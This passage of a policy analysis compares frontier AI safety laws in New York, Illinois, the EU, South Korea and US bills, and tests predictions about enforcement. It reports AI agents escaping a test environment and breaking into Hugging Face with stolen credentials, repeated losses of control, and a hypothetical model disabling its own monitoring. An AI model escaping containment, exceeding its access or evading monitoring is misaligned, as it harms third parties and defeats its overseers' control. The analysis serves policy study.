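New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed extensive amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had complained that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

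The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), copies California's definitions but is stricter in several places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how the company approaches it. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours. Large developers face penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to receive the reports and write further rules.

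From the same date, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners and three contact people. The threshold for listing an owner is 5% for a private company but 50% for a public one, so a widely held public company may have no owners to list. The first contact person is responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the state, a role that doesn't include answering for the risk. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

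Under one clause, nothing in the act stops a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm. This seems to leave open the disputes over blame that accountability rules are supposed to settle. In the earlier pharmacy case, the developer could argue that the chain that dropped its pharmacist was responsible. The clause doesn't guarantee that this argument will succeed, and it doesn't excuse the developer from reporting the incident.

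Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues see the act as part of an emerging patchwork of state rules, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. The second description fits incident reporting better, because a company that reports to each state within 72 hours will usually satisfy all three laws.

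The laws differ on when the reporting period starts. In California, it starts when the developer discovers an incident. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Suppose engineers find strong evidence in the logs on a Monday that a model has disabled its own monitoring, and the company takes three weeks to confirm it. The report could be due that Thursday in Illinois, but in California the company could argue that its 15 days began only when it confirmed the incident.

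#### The Illinois audit

Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, a requirement that California's legislators removed from SB 53. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. It must see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The disclosure and whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, and the duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later.

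Part of the auditor's job is to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the rules. The act doesn't directly order a company to appoint such people, but a company that has appointed nobody will have to publish an audit that mentions it. The word "empowerment" also gives the auditor a reason to check whether a safety chief can actually delay a release. Nguyen and colleagues call responsibility without that kind of power "nominal responsibility".

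The lead auditor, who works outside the company, must sign the report to certify its results. Apart from the contact people, none of the three state laws requires any other individual to put their name to anything. The act has no specific penalty for an auditor who certifies something false.

The Boeing case suggests that the state may not learn everything an auditor finds. In Illinois, the auditor reports to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and send the state a redacted copy. The Attorney General can ask for access, but the developer may redact trade secrets and security details. The developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents. An auditor who finds a serious danger has no duty under the act to tell the state directly, much as Boeing's representatives often had no duty to pass their concerns to the FAA. Unlike those representatives, however,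 Illinois auditors are not employees of the company they review.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider", the company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

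These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

The AI Office has better access to information than any of the American state bodies. It can demand documents and test a model itself, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access or gives a misleading answer. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no such power over models.

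A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling a model there, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The representative keeps the documentation and deals with the AI Office. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, it must resign and tell the Office why. The representative can be a company, so this rule doesn't guarantee that any individual will be held accountable.

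The Act sets a less precise deadline than the state laws, requiring providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for companies that sign its safety chapter. They agree to send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

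#### Responsibility inside the company

The Code comes closer than any of these laws to a named-person rule. In Commitment 8 of its safety chapter, signatories agree to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. They have to allocate four jobs:

- **Oversight.** A committee of the board, or another independent body, supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
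- **Ownership.** Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, manage it and lead the response to serious incidents. They pass narrower responsibilities down to the managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring.** At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps with this work and checks it. This person may not also run research or product development.
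- **Assurance.** Somebody such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

These arrangements are presumed sufficient under the Code, but a signatory can choose others that suit its structure, and smaller companies can use simpler ones. Signatories also agree to give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to let employees challenge decisions about risk without retaliation.

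Suppose a new model turns out to be good at finding flaws in hospital software. Under the Code, the head of research owns the risks her department creates, so she can't say that safety was the risk officer's job. The risk officer can't say that he was too busy launching the product, because he isn't allowed to run product development. The board's committee should have heard from both of them. This is a sensible solution to the problem of many hands inside one company, though it doesn't settle who answers among several companies.

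The Code specifies roles rather than named people, and the AI Act doesn't name anyone either. Signatories describe how they allocate responsibility in a safety framework that they send to the AI Office, so officials can find out which role to ask about. A British bank executive needs a regulator's approval and can be fined personally, whereas an AI executive under the Code answers to her own board, and the Commission can fine only the company.

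The Code is also voluntary. When it opened for signature in July 2025, Meta declined to sign. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, at least until the EU adopts formal technical standards. A company that doesn't sign must still meet every duty in the Act, but has to show by other adequate means that it complies.

Breaking a commitment in the Code may be evidence of a violation of the AI Act, but it isn't itself a violation. If a signatory appointed a risk officer but gave him no staff and kept the test results from him, the Commission couldn't fine the company simply for ignoring Commitment 8. But it could argue that a company run this way hadn't properly assessed or reduced the risks, as the Act requires, and fine the company for that.

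The Code may matter outside Europe too. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that signatories will follow its safety measures everywhere, because the measures apply to the model itself, which would be expensive to change for each market. That is plausible for pre-release tests but less so for documents, since a company can easily write one set for EU regulators and a shorter one for everyone else.

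### South Korea

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires operators of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a domestic agent, and the agent's violations count as the company's own.

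The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The same maximum applies to a company that doesn't appoint a required agent or doesn't tell users in advance that they are dealing with certain kinds of AI. A company that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then ignores an order from the ministry.

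The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year to let companies adjust, so it won't normally impose these fines before 2027. The act identifies a company, a ministry and a penalty, but the fine is too small to worry a company that can afford to train such a model. An order to suspend a service is a more serious threat because it could cost the company far more.

### Three proposals in Congress

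The United States has no equivalent federal statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on 4 December, compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to check the models.

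The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. This would go further than the state laws, which punish a company for missing a report or breaking its framework but create no new liability for the resulting harm. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the bill would include civil penalties. The Commerce Secretary would receive emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

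The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the earlier version, which would have required audits and incident reports under uniform national standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that it let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. The group also pointed out that the bill would override state laws at once, while the private auditors meant to check companies would take years to establish. During those years, developers would have had no working body to answer to for many of their duties.

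Federal officials are acting ahead of Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, a year before Illinois's audit duty begins.

### How the laws compare

The table applies the accountability test to each law's rule on serious incidents. For the three proposals, it gives the main check on a model instead.

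| Law and status | Who owes the duty, and to whom | Trigger and deadline | Main consequence | Individual named | Public body that answers if oversight fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53.** In force | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | None | The office and the Attorney General send the Legislature yearly reports from 2027 |
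| **New York, RAISE Act.** From 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Contact people | The office sends political leaders a yearly report from 2028 |
| **Illinois.** From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Frontier developer, to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Contact people; an outside auditor who signs | The agency sends the legislature a yearly report from 2029 |
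| **EU, AI Act.** In force | Provider, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal of the model | None in the Act; roles in the Code | The Commission, to the European Parliament and the EU courts |
| **South Korea, AI Framework Act.** In force, fines on hold | Operator, to the science ministry | No deadline for single incidents | An order to stop or correct; up to 30 million won for ignoring it | None | The ministry, to the National Assembly under its ordinary powers |
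| **MONITOR Act.** Not enacted | Developer, to a Commerce Department regulator | Approval before release | No release without approval | None reported | The department, to Congress under its ordinary powers |
| **FRONTIER Act, revised.** Not enacted | Developer, to a Commerce Department regulator | Evaluation by independent organisations | Government can block a model | None reported | As above |
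| **SAFE AI Act.** Not enacted | Developer, to a Commerce Department regulator | Government tests before internal or outside use | Civil penalties, a blocked release, liability to third parties | None reported | As above |

Every enacted law in the table identifies the company that owes the duty and the public body it answers to. The three state laws also set deadlines in hours or days and penalties for large developers. This specificity is an exception to the pattern in the twenty-jurisdiction study, which left out the United States. It also weakens the suggestion that officials can't be specific about a technology they don't fully understand, since legislators defined a frontier model and an incident and set a deadline.

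The penalties vary much more than the duties. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum penalty is 0.01% of revenue for one violation in California, 0.03% for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois, and 3% in the EU. A state could sue over several violations at once, but California would need 300 to match the EU's maximum. Companies also face some pressure beyond the money, because a $1 million penalty may still embarrass them and a lawsuit makes their conduct public.

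The fifth column shows that none of the enacted laws makes a particular executive answer to a regulator for a model's safety, which is the best support for the view that AI rules name nobody. There are reasonable grounds for this omission, since a frontier model is the work of hundreds of people and a company could appoint a powerless safety chief to take the blame. But British legislators faced the same difficulties with banks and still made executives answer, and the EU's Code already contains most of the list of responsibilities that a similar rule for AI would need.

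### If the regulator does nothing

The final column is less reassuring than it looks. In California, New York and Illinois, the body that receives incident reports "shall" review them, but none of the three laws sets a deadline for doing so. Each state's yearly report must cover the incidents that officials have reviewed. If a developer told California in March that its model had been deceiving it, and officials didn't review the incident until the following year, the state could lawfully omit it from the first year's report. Legislators would see a short list and might conclude that there had been few incidents. Outsiders couldn't easily discover the mistake, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

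SB 53 also does not require California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, to tell the Attorney General, who can sue, though the office may pass a report on. New York's office must at least "consider" telling the state's attorney general. Illinois avoids the problem by requiring developers to report to both the office and the attorney general at once.

California might also never learn of some incidents. The state can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, even when that rule doesn't require them to report anything to California. New York has a similar option but requires a copy of the report.

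Voters in all three states elect their attorneys general separately from the governor, so if nobody sues after a disaster, the governor can point to another politician. This fits the earlier finding that an independent enforcer makes a precise law less risky for whoever signs it. But giving enforcement to attorneys general is weak evidence of a motive to avoid blame, because they also bring many other kinds of civil cases. The federal proposals would divide the roles in a similar way, with members of Congress getting credit for the law and a Commerce Secretary having to decide whether to block a model.

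EU law puts more pressure on the regulator, although most of it comes from outside the AI Act. The European Parliament can question and dismiss the Commission, the European Ombudsman can investigate maladministration, and the EU courts can in some cases rule that the Commission unlawfully failed to act. The Act also requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. But the Act sets no deadline for the Office to finish investigating a model. The same omission let data protection cases in Ireland run for years.

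Lack of staff is a more ordinary reason for a regulator to do nothing, and the newer state laws improve on SB 53 on this point. New York and Illinois will divide the cost of running their regulatory systems among the large developers, so their regulators will depend less on the state budget. New York's office must also send its yearly report to the governor, the minority leaders of both chambers and the ranking members of two committees, some of whom will have a political interest in asking what it leaves out.

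## Predictions for enforcement and the record so far

Frontier AI laws have gaps on executives, safe conduct and regulators' own deadlines. If enforcement has the same gaps, and officials also try to avoid blame, the first cases should follow a pattern that six predictions describe.

1. Officials will take little action until an incident becomes visible. A regulator who stops a dangerous launch gets little credit, and the company may blame her for lost business. Once an accident makes the news, doing nothing becomes the riskier choice. A fine or lawsuit over a danger that hadn't yet harmed anyone would count against this prediction.

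2. Prosecutors will build their cases on general law more than on frontier AI statutes. The new statutes have narrow definitions and, in the United States, small penalties, while laws on unfair business practices cover almost any conduct and prosecutors know how to use them. A major early case that rested mainly on SB 53 or a similar law would count against it.

3. The first charges under a frontier AI statute will concern missing or false documents, and charges about unsafe conduct will come later. It is easier to prove that a company failed to file a report than that it ran a careless experiment, and the state laws set few standards for experiments anyway. The prediction fails if the first charge is about a dangerous test.

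4. Officials will charge companies and spare senior individuals. No enacted frontier AI law makes an executive answer, so a prosecutor would have to work out from scratch who knew what. A case against a chief executive would count against this.

5. Public bodies won't have to answer for failed oversight. Their duties seldom have deadlines, so it is hard to show that they neglected one, and the politicians who could order an inquiry might have to appear at it. A hearing, audit or court case about a regulator's failure to act would be evidence to the contrary.

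6. After an incident, legislators will pass laws that name somebody to answer for that kind of failure. Public anger makes vague wording more dangerous for them than precise wording. The prediction fails if they only add technical requirements, and its mechanism looks doubtful if they name people without waiting for an incident.

Technical uncertainty and industry lobbying would produce some of the same results.

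| Prediction | What technical uncertainty predicts | What lobbying predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Little action before a visible incident | Officials act on new evidence, including alarming test results that hurt nobody | Officials do little even after an incident, unless the company has lost its political support |
| General law more than AI statutes | General law at first, then more cases under AI statutes as definitions improve | General law, because AI companies had less influence over it, followed by requests for protection from it |
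| Documents before conduct | The same, because experts disagree about what safe conduct is | The same, with small fines |
| Companies charged, individuals spared | Charges against individuals once internal records show who knew | No charges against individuals, even if the records are damning |
| Public bodies don't answer | Open inquiries into what regulators missed, so that they can learn from it | Nothing definite, though companies might welcome an inquiry into somebody else |
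| Laws name somebody after an incident | Laws close the technical gap that the incident exposed | Laws pass once leading companies accept them, in wording close to what the companies asked for |

All the explanations predict the same order for document and conduct cases, so that order isn't evidence for one explanation over another. The treatment of public bodies is more informative, because only blame avoidance gives officials a reason to keep an inquiry away from their own offices.

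Blame avoidance does not clearly predict whether executives will be held accountable, because a famous chief executive is a very good target for an official who wants to shift blame onto an identifiable party. The prediction that individuals will escape accountability therefore rests on the gaps in the statutes, whatever the officials' motives.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil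 Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it days later.

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but the state said the hack didn't meet the act's reporting threshold, Pho reported. The rule normally requires a death or injury, and stealing data doesn't count as either.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation anyway. At the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI had disclosed the attack. That is quick compared with the five years it took to penalise TSB's Carlos Abarca, although filing a lawsuit only starts a case.

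#### The laws behind the lawsuit

The complaint's title page cites two California laws, neither of which is about AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers conditions that endanger a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it threatens any computer connected to the internet.

Under these laws, he can challenge both what OpenAI told people and what it did. He alleges that the company assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experiments. He also alleges that it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, deliberately left out the safeguards used in its public products, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

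The gap in SB 53's reporting rule doesn't fully explain why Bonta turned to general law. The act also penalizes a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, and he alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. Those policies may differ from the published framework, or he may have preferred a law with broader remedies. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

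#### Defendants, remedies and OpenAI's reply

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1–100", which are placeholders for people or companies that the state may identify later. The suit names no executive, but the state could add one in place of a Doe.

He is asking the court for civil penalties, an order to end the nuisance and an injunction that would change how OpenAI does business. He also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he calls risky. An injunction could matter more than the money because it could force OpenAI to change its research, for example if a judge ordered the company to keep its most dangerous experiments off any network connected to the internet.

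OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri told Boone that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. Models from other companies have also broken into outside systems, so the complaint about selective enforcement is fair, but it is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

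The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has explained, and no court has decided who is right. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling, saying it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

The investigation, which relied on a subpoena and a broad law, has nonetheless brought out facts that SB 53's reporting rule might have missed. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had no duty to report those events under SB 53 unless they injured somebody or met another part of the act's definition.

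This is poor evidence for a simple link between gaps in a text and weak enforcement. The gap in SB 53 didn't stop the state from suing, just as the vagueness of the US ban on unfair practices didn't stop the Federal Trade Commission. The SB 53 gap did affect the timing, because the state could ask detailed questions only after the attack had become public.

### Florida sues a chief executive

Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT seven weeks before the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The defendants are five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The ten counts draw on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on older legal doctrines, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants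 damages, an injunction, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation.

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI and Altman put speed and profit ahead of users' safety and disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. In the complaint, he asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for harm to Floridians.

A prosecutor can evidently pursue an executive without a statute that names a responsible executive, but Florida will have to prove Altman's own part in what happened. If a safety team wrote a memo warning that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, and the memo never reached him, that would help him against an accusation of recklessness. But under a rule like Britain's for bank executives, a regulator could ask why he hadn't set up a way for such memos to reach him.

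The case also followed reports of harm, though of a different kind from the Hugging Face attack. Boone reports that by November at least eight states had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into the chatbot and would keep improving it.

### The EU's first requests

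The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began. It called each one a "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, found them more complicated than that title suggests.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The office chose developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions.

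The Commission also asked developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after its release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that some providers did not receive this request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Skipping those providers may be a sensible use of a small staff, but it also gives companies a reason to cooperate informally, where outsiders can't see what they were asked.

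#### Incidents during testing

The Commission then turned to the summer's break-ins. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

Virkkunen didn't name the two companies in a speech in October, but the Commission named them a month later. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says officials asked for every instance in which a model had breached containment, and asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. An independent panel of scientists contributed some of the questions.

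It isn't clear that the AI Act covers what happened. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the law extends to models that escape from a testing environment, and lawyers told reporters that its research exemption covers testing. A company could argue that a model was exempt when it attacked somebody because it was still an experiment. The Commission could reply that the company already sells related models in Europe and that its testing is part of how it manages their risks.

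So California's and the EU's laws may not have covered the first serious incident. The attack caused too little of the kind of harm that California's law covers, and it may have come too early in the model's lifecycle for the EU's law to apply.

The AI Office can still request information, and if a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine it for not responding. Mätzler adds that the Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models. Those channels could help the Office learn of concerns that would otherwise stay inside a company, as Boeing employees' worries about the 737 MAX did. As of late November, the Commission had announced no fine under these powers.

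### Advice in South Korea

South Korea offers little enforcement to study because the grace period under its AI Framework Act hasn't ended. The science ministry has mostly been answering companies' questions. By September its support desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about the duty to be transparent with users (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Companies were still unsure when they must label AI-generated content and which systems count as "high-impact".

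Kang Ji-won, a Korean lawyer, made a more basic criticism in November, saying that the act leaves unclear who owes which duties and lacks adequate procedures for deciding responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system's action causes an accident (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

The Korean government announced national AI ethics principles in August, with three core values and seven guidelines. The principles have no legal force (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*), and the government plans to follow them with examples and checklists that companies apply to themselves. Such documents may help companies that want to behave well, but officials can't enforce them.

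Fines are deliberately withheld during a grace period, so their absence doesn't show whether the ministry is willing to impose them. The test will be how it responds when a company breaks the rules after the grace period ends.

### What a company risks by breaking the law

A fine deters a company only if the company expects to pay it. The simplest estimate multiplies the penalty by the chance that the state both discovers a violation and imposes the penalty:

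**expected penalty = chance of detection and punishment × penalty**

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the act's $500 million revenue threshold.

For the smaller company in this table, 3% of revenue would be $15 million. The EU's cap is the higher of that amount and a fixed €15 million, which is $17.25 million at an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, so the fixed sum applies.

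| Chance of detection and punishment | SB 53, one violation | EU, company with $500 million in revenue | EU, company with $10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $17.25 million | $300 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $8.63 million | $150 million |
| 20% | $200,000 | $3.45 million | $60 million |
| 5% | $50,000 | $863,000 | $15 million |
| 1% | $10,000 | $172,500 | $3 million |

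Suppose a company promised in its published framework to have an outside laboratory test each model, and each test costs $400,000. In California, if the company considers only the fine, it saves money by skipping the test unless the chance of being fined is above 40%. Under the EU's maximum fine, that threshold is about 2.3% for the smaller company and 0.13% for the larger one.

Hiding an incident can be even more attractive. If reporting a loss of control would cost a company $3 million in legal fees and delays, hiding it would be cheaper even if the state were certain to find out and impose a single $1 million penalty. In the EU, a roughly 17% chance of being caught would be enough to make reporting cheaper for the smaller company, and a 1% chance would be enough for the larger one.

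These figures use the highest possible penalties, and regulators often impose much less. In Ireland, large data protection fines have gone unpaid for years while companies appealed. However, California can charge several violations at once, and a company that is sued may lose customers and staff, as well as its executives' time. Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection, and SB 53 protects some of them.

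General law can also bring much larger penalties, which helps explain why prosecutors use it. At Florida's rate of $10,000 per violation, 100 violations match SB 53's $1 million maximum. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so reaching $1 million takes at least 400. If a court counted each misled customer as a violation, a company that misled a million customers in the state would face a maximum of $2.5 billion, though a judge could award far less.

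### How the predictions did

All six predictions date from December 2026. Several describe events that had already happened by then, so those results deserve less weight than a forecast published in January.

| Prediction | Result so far | Framed after the events it describes? |
|---|---|---|
| Little action before a visible incident | Supported | Yes |
| Cases built on general law more than on frontier AI statutes | Supported | Yes |
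| Statutory charges about documents before charges about conduct | Undecided | No |
| Companies charged and senior individuals spared | Contradicted | Yes |
| Public bodies not called to answer for failed oversight | Undecided | Partly |
| New laws naming someone after an incident | Undecided | Partly |

#### Before and after the incident

California's attorney general brought no publicly known case under SB 53 between January and the attack on Hugging Face, then sued within four months of learning about the attack. The states that sued over chatbots also acted after reports of harm.

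The EU's record is less clear. The AI Office couldn't use its powers before August, so its first requests would have come after the July attack whatever the reason. The copyright questions also went to more than 30 companies without a dramatic incident prompting them. A request is milder than a lawsuit, but it shows a regulator acting on dull, predictable breaches.

The lawsuit against OpenAI is hard to explain by lobbying alone, because OpenAI has a record of influencing state AI laws and still couldn't prevent it. Technical uncertainty explains it somewhat better, since the attack gave officials new evidence about what agents can do. Blame avoidance also fits, but so does the simplest explanation, that Bonta believes OpenAI broke the law. An elected prosecutor can also expect credit for suing a powerful company, which is a separate motive from avoiding blame.

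#### General law and the new statutes

A charitable explanation for the heavy use of general law is the "evidence dilemma" described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*. Policymakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. On this view, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws, so a first year without charges needn't mean it has failed.

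The Hugging Face attack was the sort of evidence such a law should collect, but the reporting rule didn't require OpenAI to report it to the state. *Trust but Verify* itself calls on California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

No charges are known to have been brought under a frontier AI statute yet, so it is too early to say whether cases about documents will come first. Bonta's suit against OpenAI doesn't test the prediction, because it alleges both misleading statements and unsafe testing, and it relies on other laws. The EU's requests also cover both kinds of issue. The copyright requests slightly support the prediction, because the AI Office singled out companies that hadn't published a required form, but these requests are not charges.

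#### Executives

Florida's case against Altman contradicts the prediction that officials would spare senior individuals. California's suit fits the prediction so far, but that could change if the state replaces one of its placeholder defendants with an executive. The narrower claim that no official has charged an individual under a frontier AI statute is still true, but the way legislators wrote those statutes made that nearly inevitable.

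The Florida case also supports the idea that an official gains by naming someone outside government. Uthmeier is not responsible for how OpenAI trains its models, so putting the company's chief executive on trial draws no attention to any failure by Uthmeier's own office.

#### Public bodies

Politicians have blamed one another for California's narrow law. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed the earlier and tougher SB 1047. Eight members of Congress from California had intervened in the debate over that bill, and they had to answer for that choice only to voters.

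It is also unclear which public body failed. SB 53 didn't require any office to check whether a company's testing environment was secure, so no official neglected that duty. The legislature could ask why the law left out this check, but it would be questioning its own decision. The lack of any known inquiry into oversight is therefore only weak evidence that officials are protecting themselves.

#### New laws

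The timing of recent laws doesn't fit the last prediction very well. Illinois legislators didn't need a scandal to require a yearly audit whose results a lead auditor must sign. The state enacted the requirement on 6 July, about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

Between 22 June and 3 August, members of South Korea's parliament introduced nine bills to amend the AI Framework Act, as 안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One bill, introduced on 25 June, would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. The attack at Hugging Face, which became public almost a month later, involved a similar problem. Another bill, introduced on 3 August, would let the government designate and manage high-risk models that could threaten national security or public safety. 안 does not report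 that either bill names an individual.

In the United States, the liability rule in the draft SAFE AI Act would closely fit the Hugging Face attack. If Congress passes the rule as drafted, that will clearly support the prediction, because the law would make the developer liable for the harm itself. If California only widens its definition of a reportable incident, technical uncertainty will seem the better explanation there.

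The prediction about public bodies will get its first proper test in 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general must begin reporting to the legislature every year. Legislators could then ask what either office knew about OpenAI's 80 losses of control before the attorney general started asking about them.
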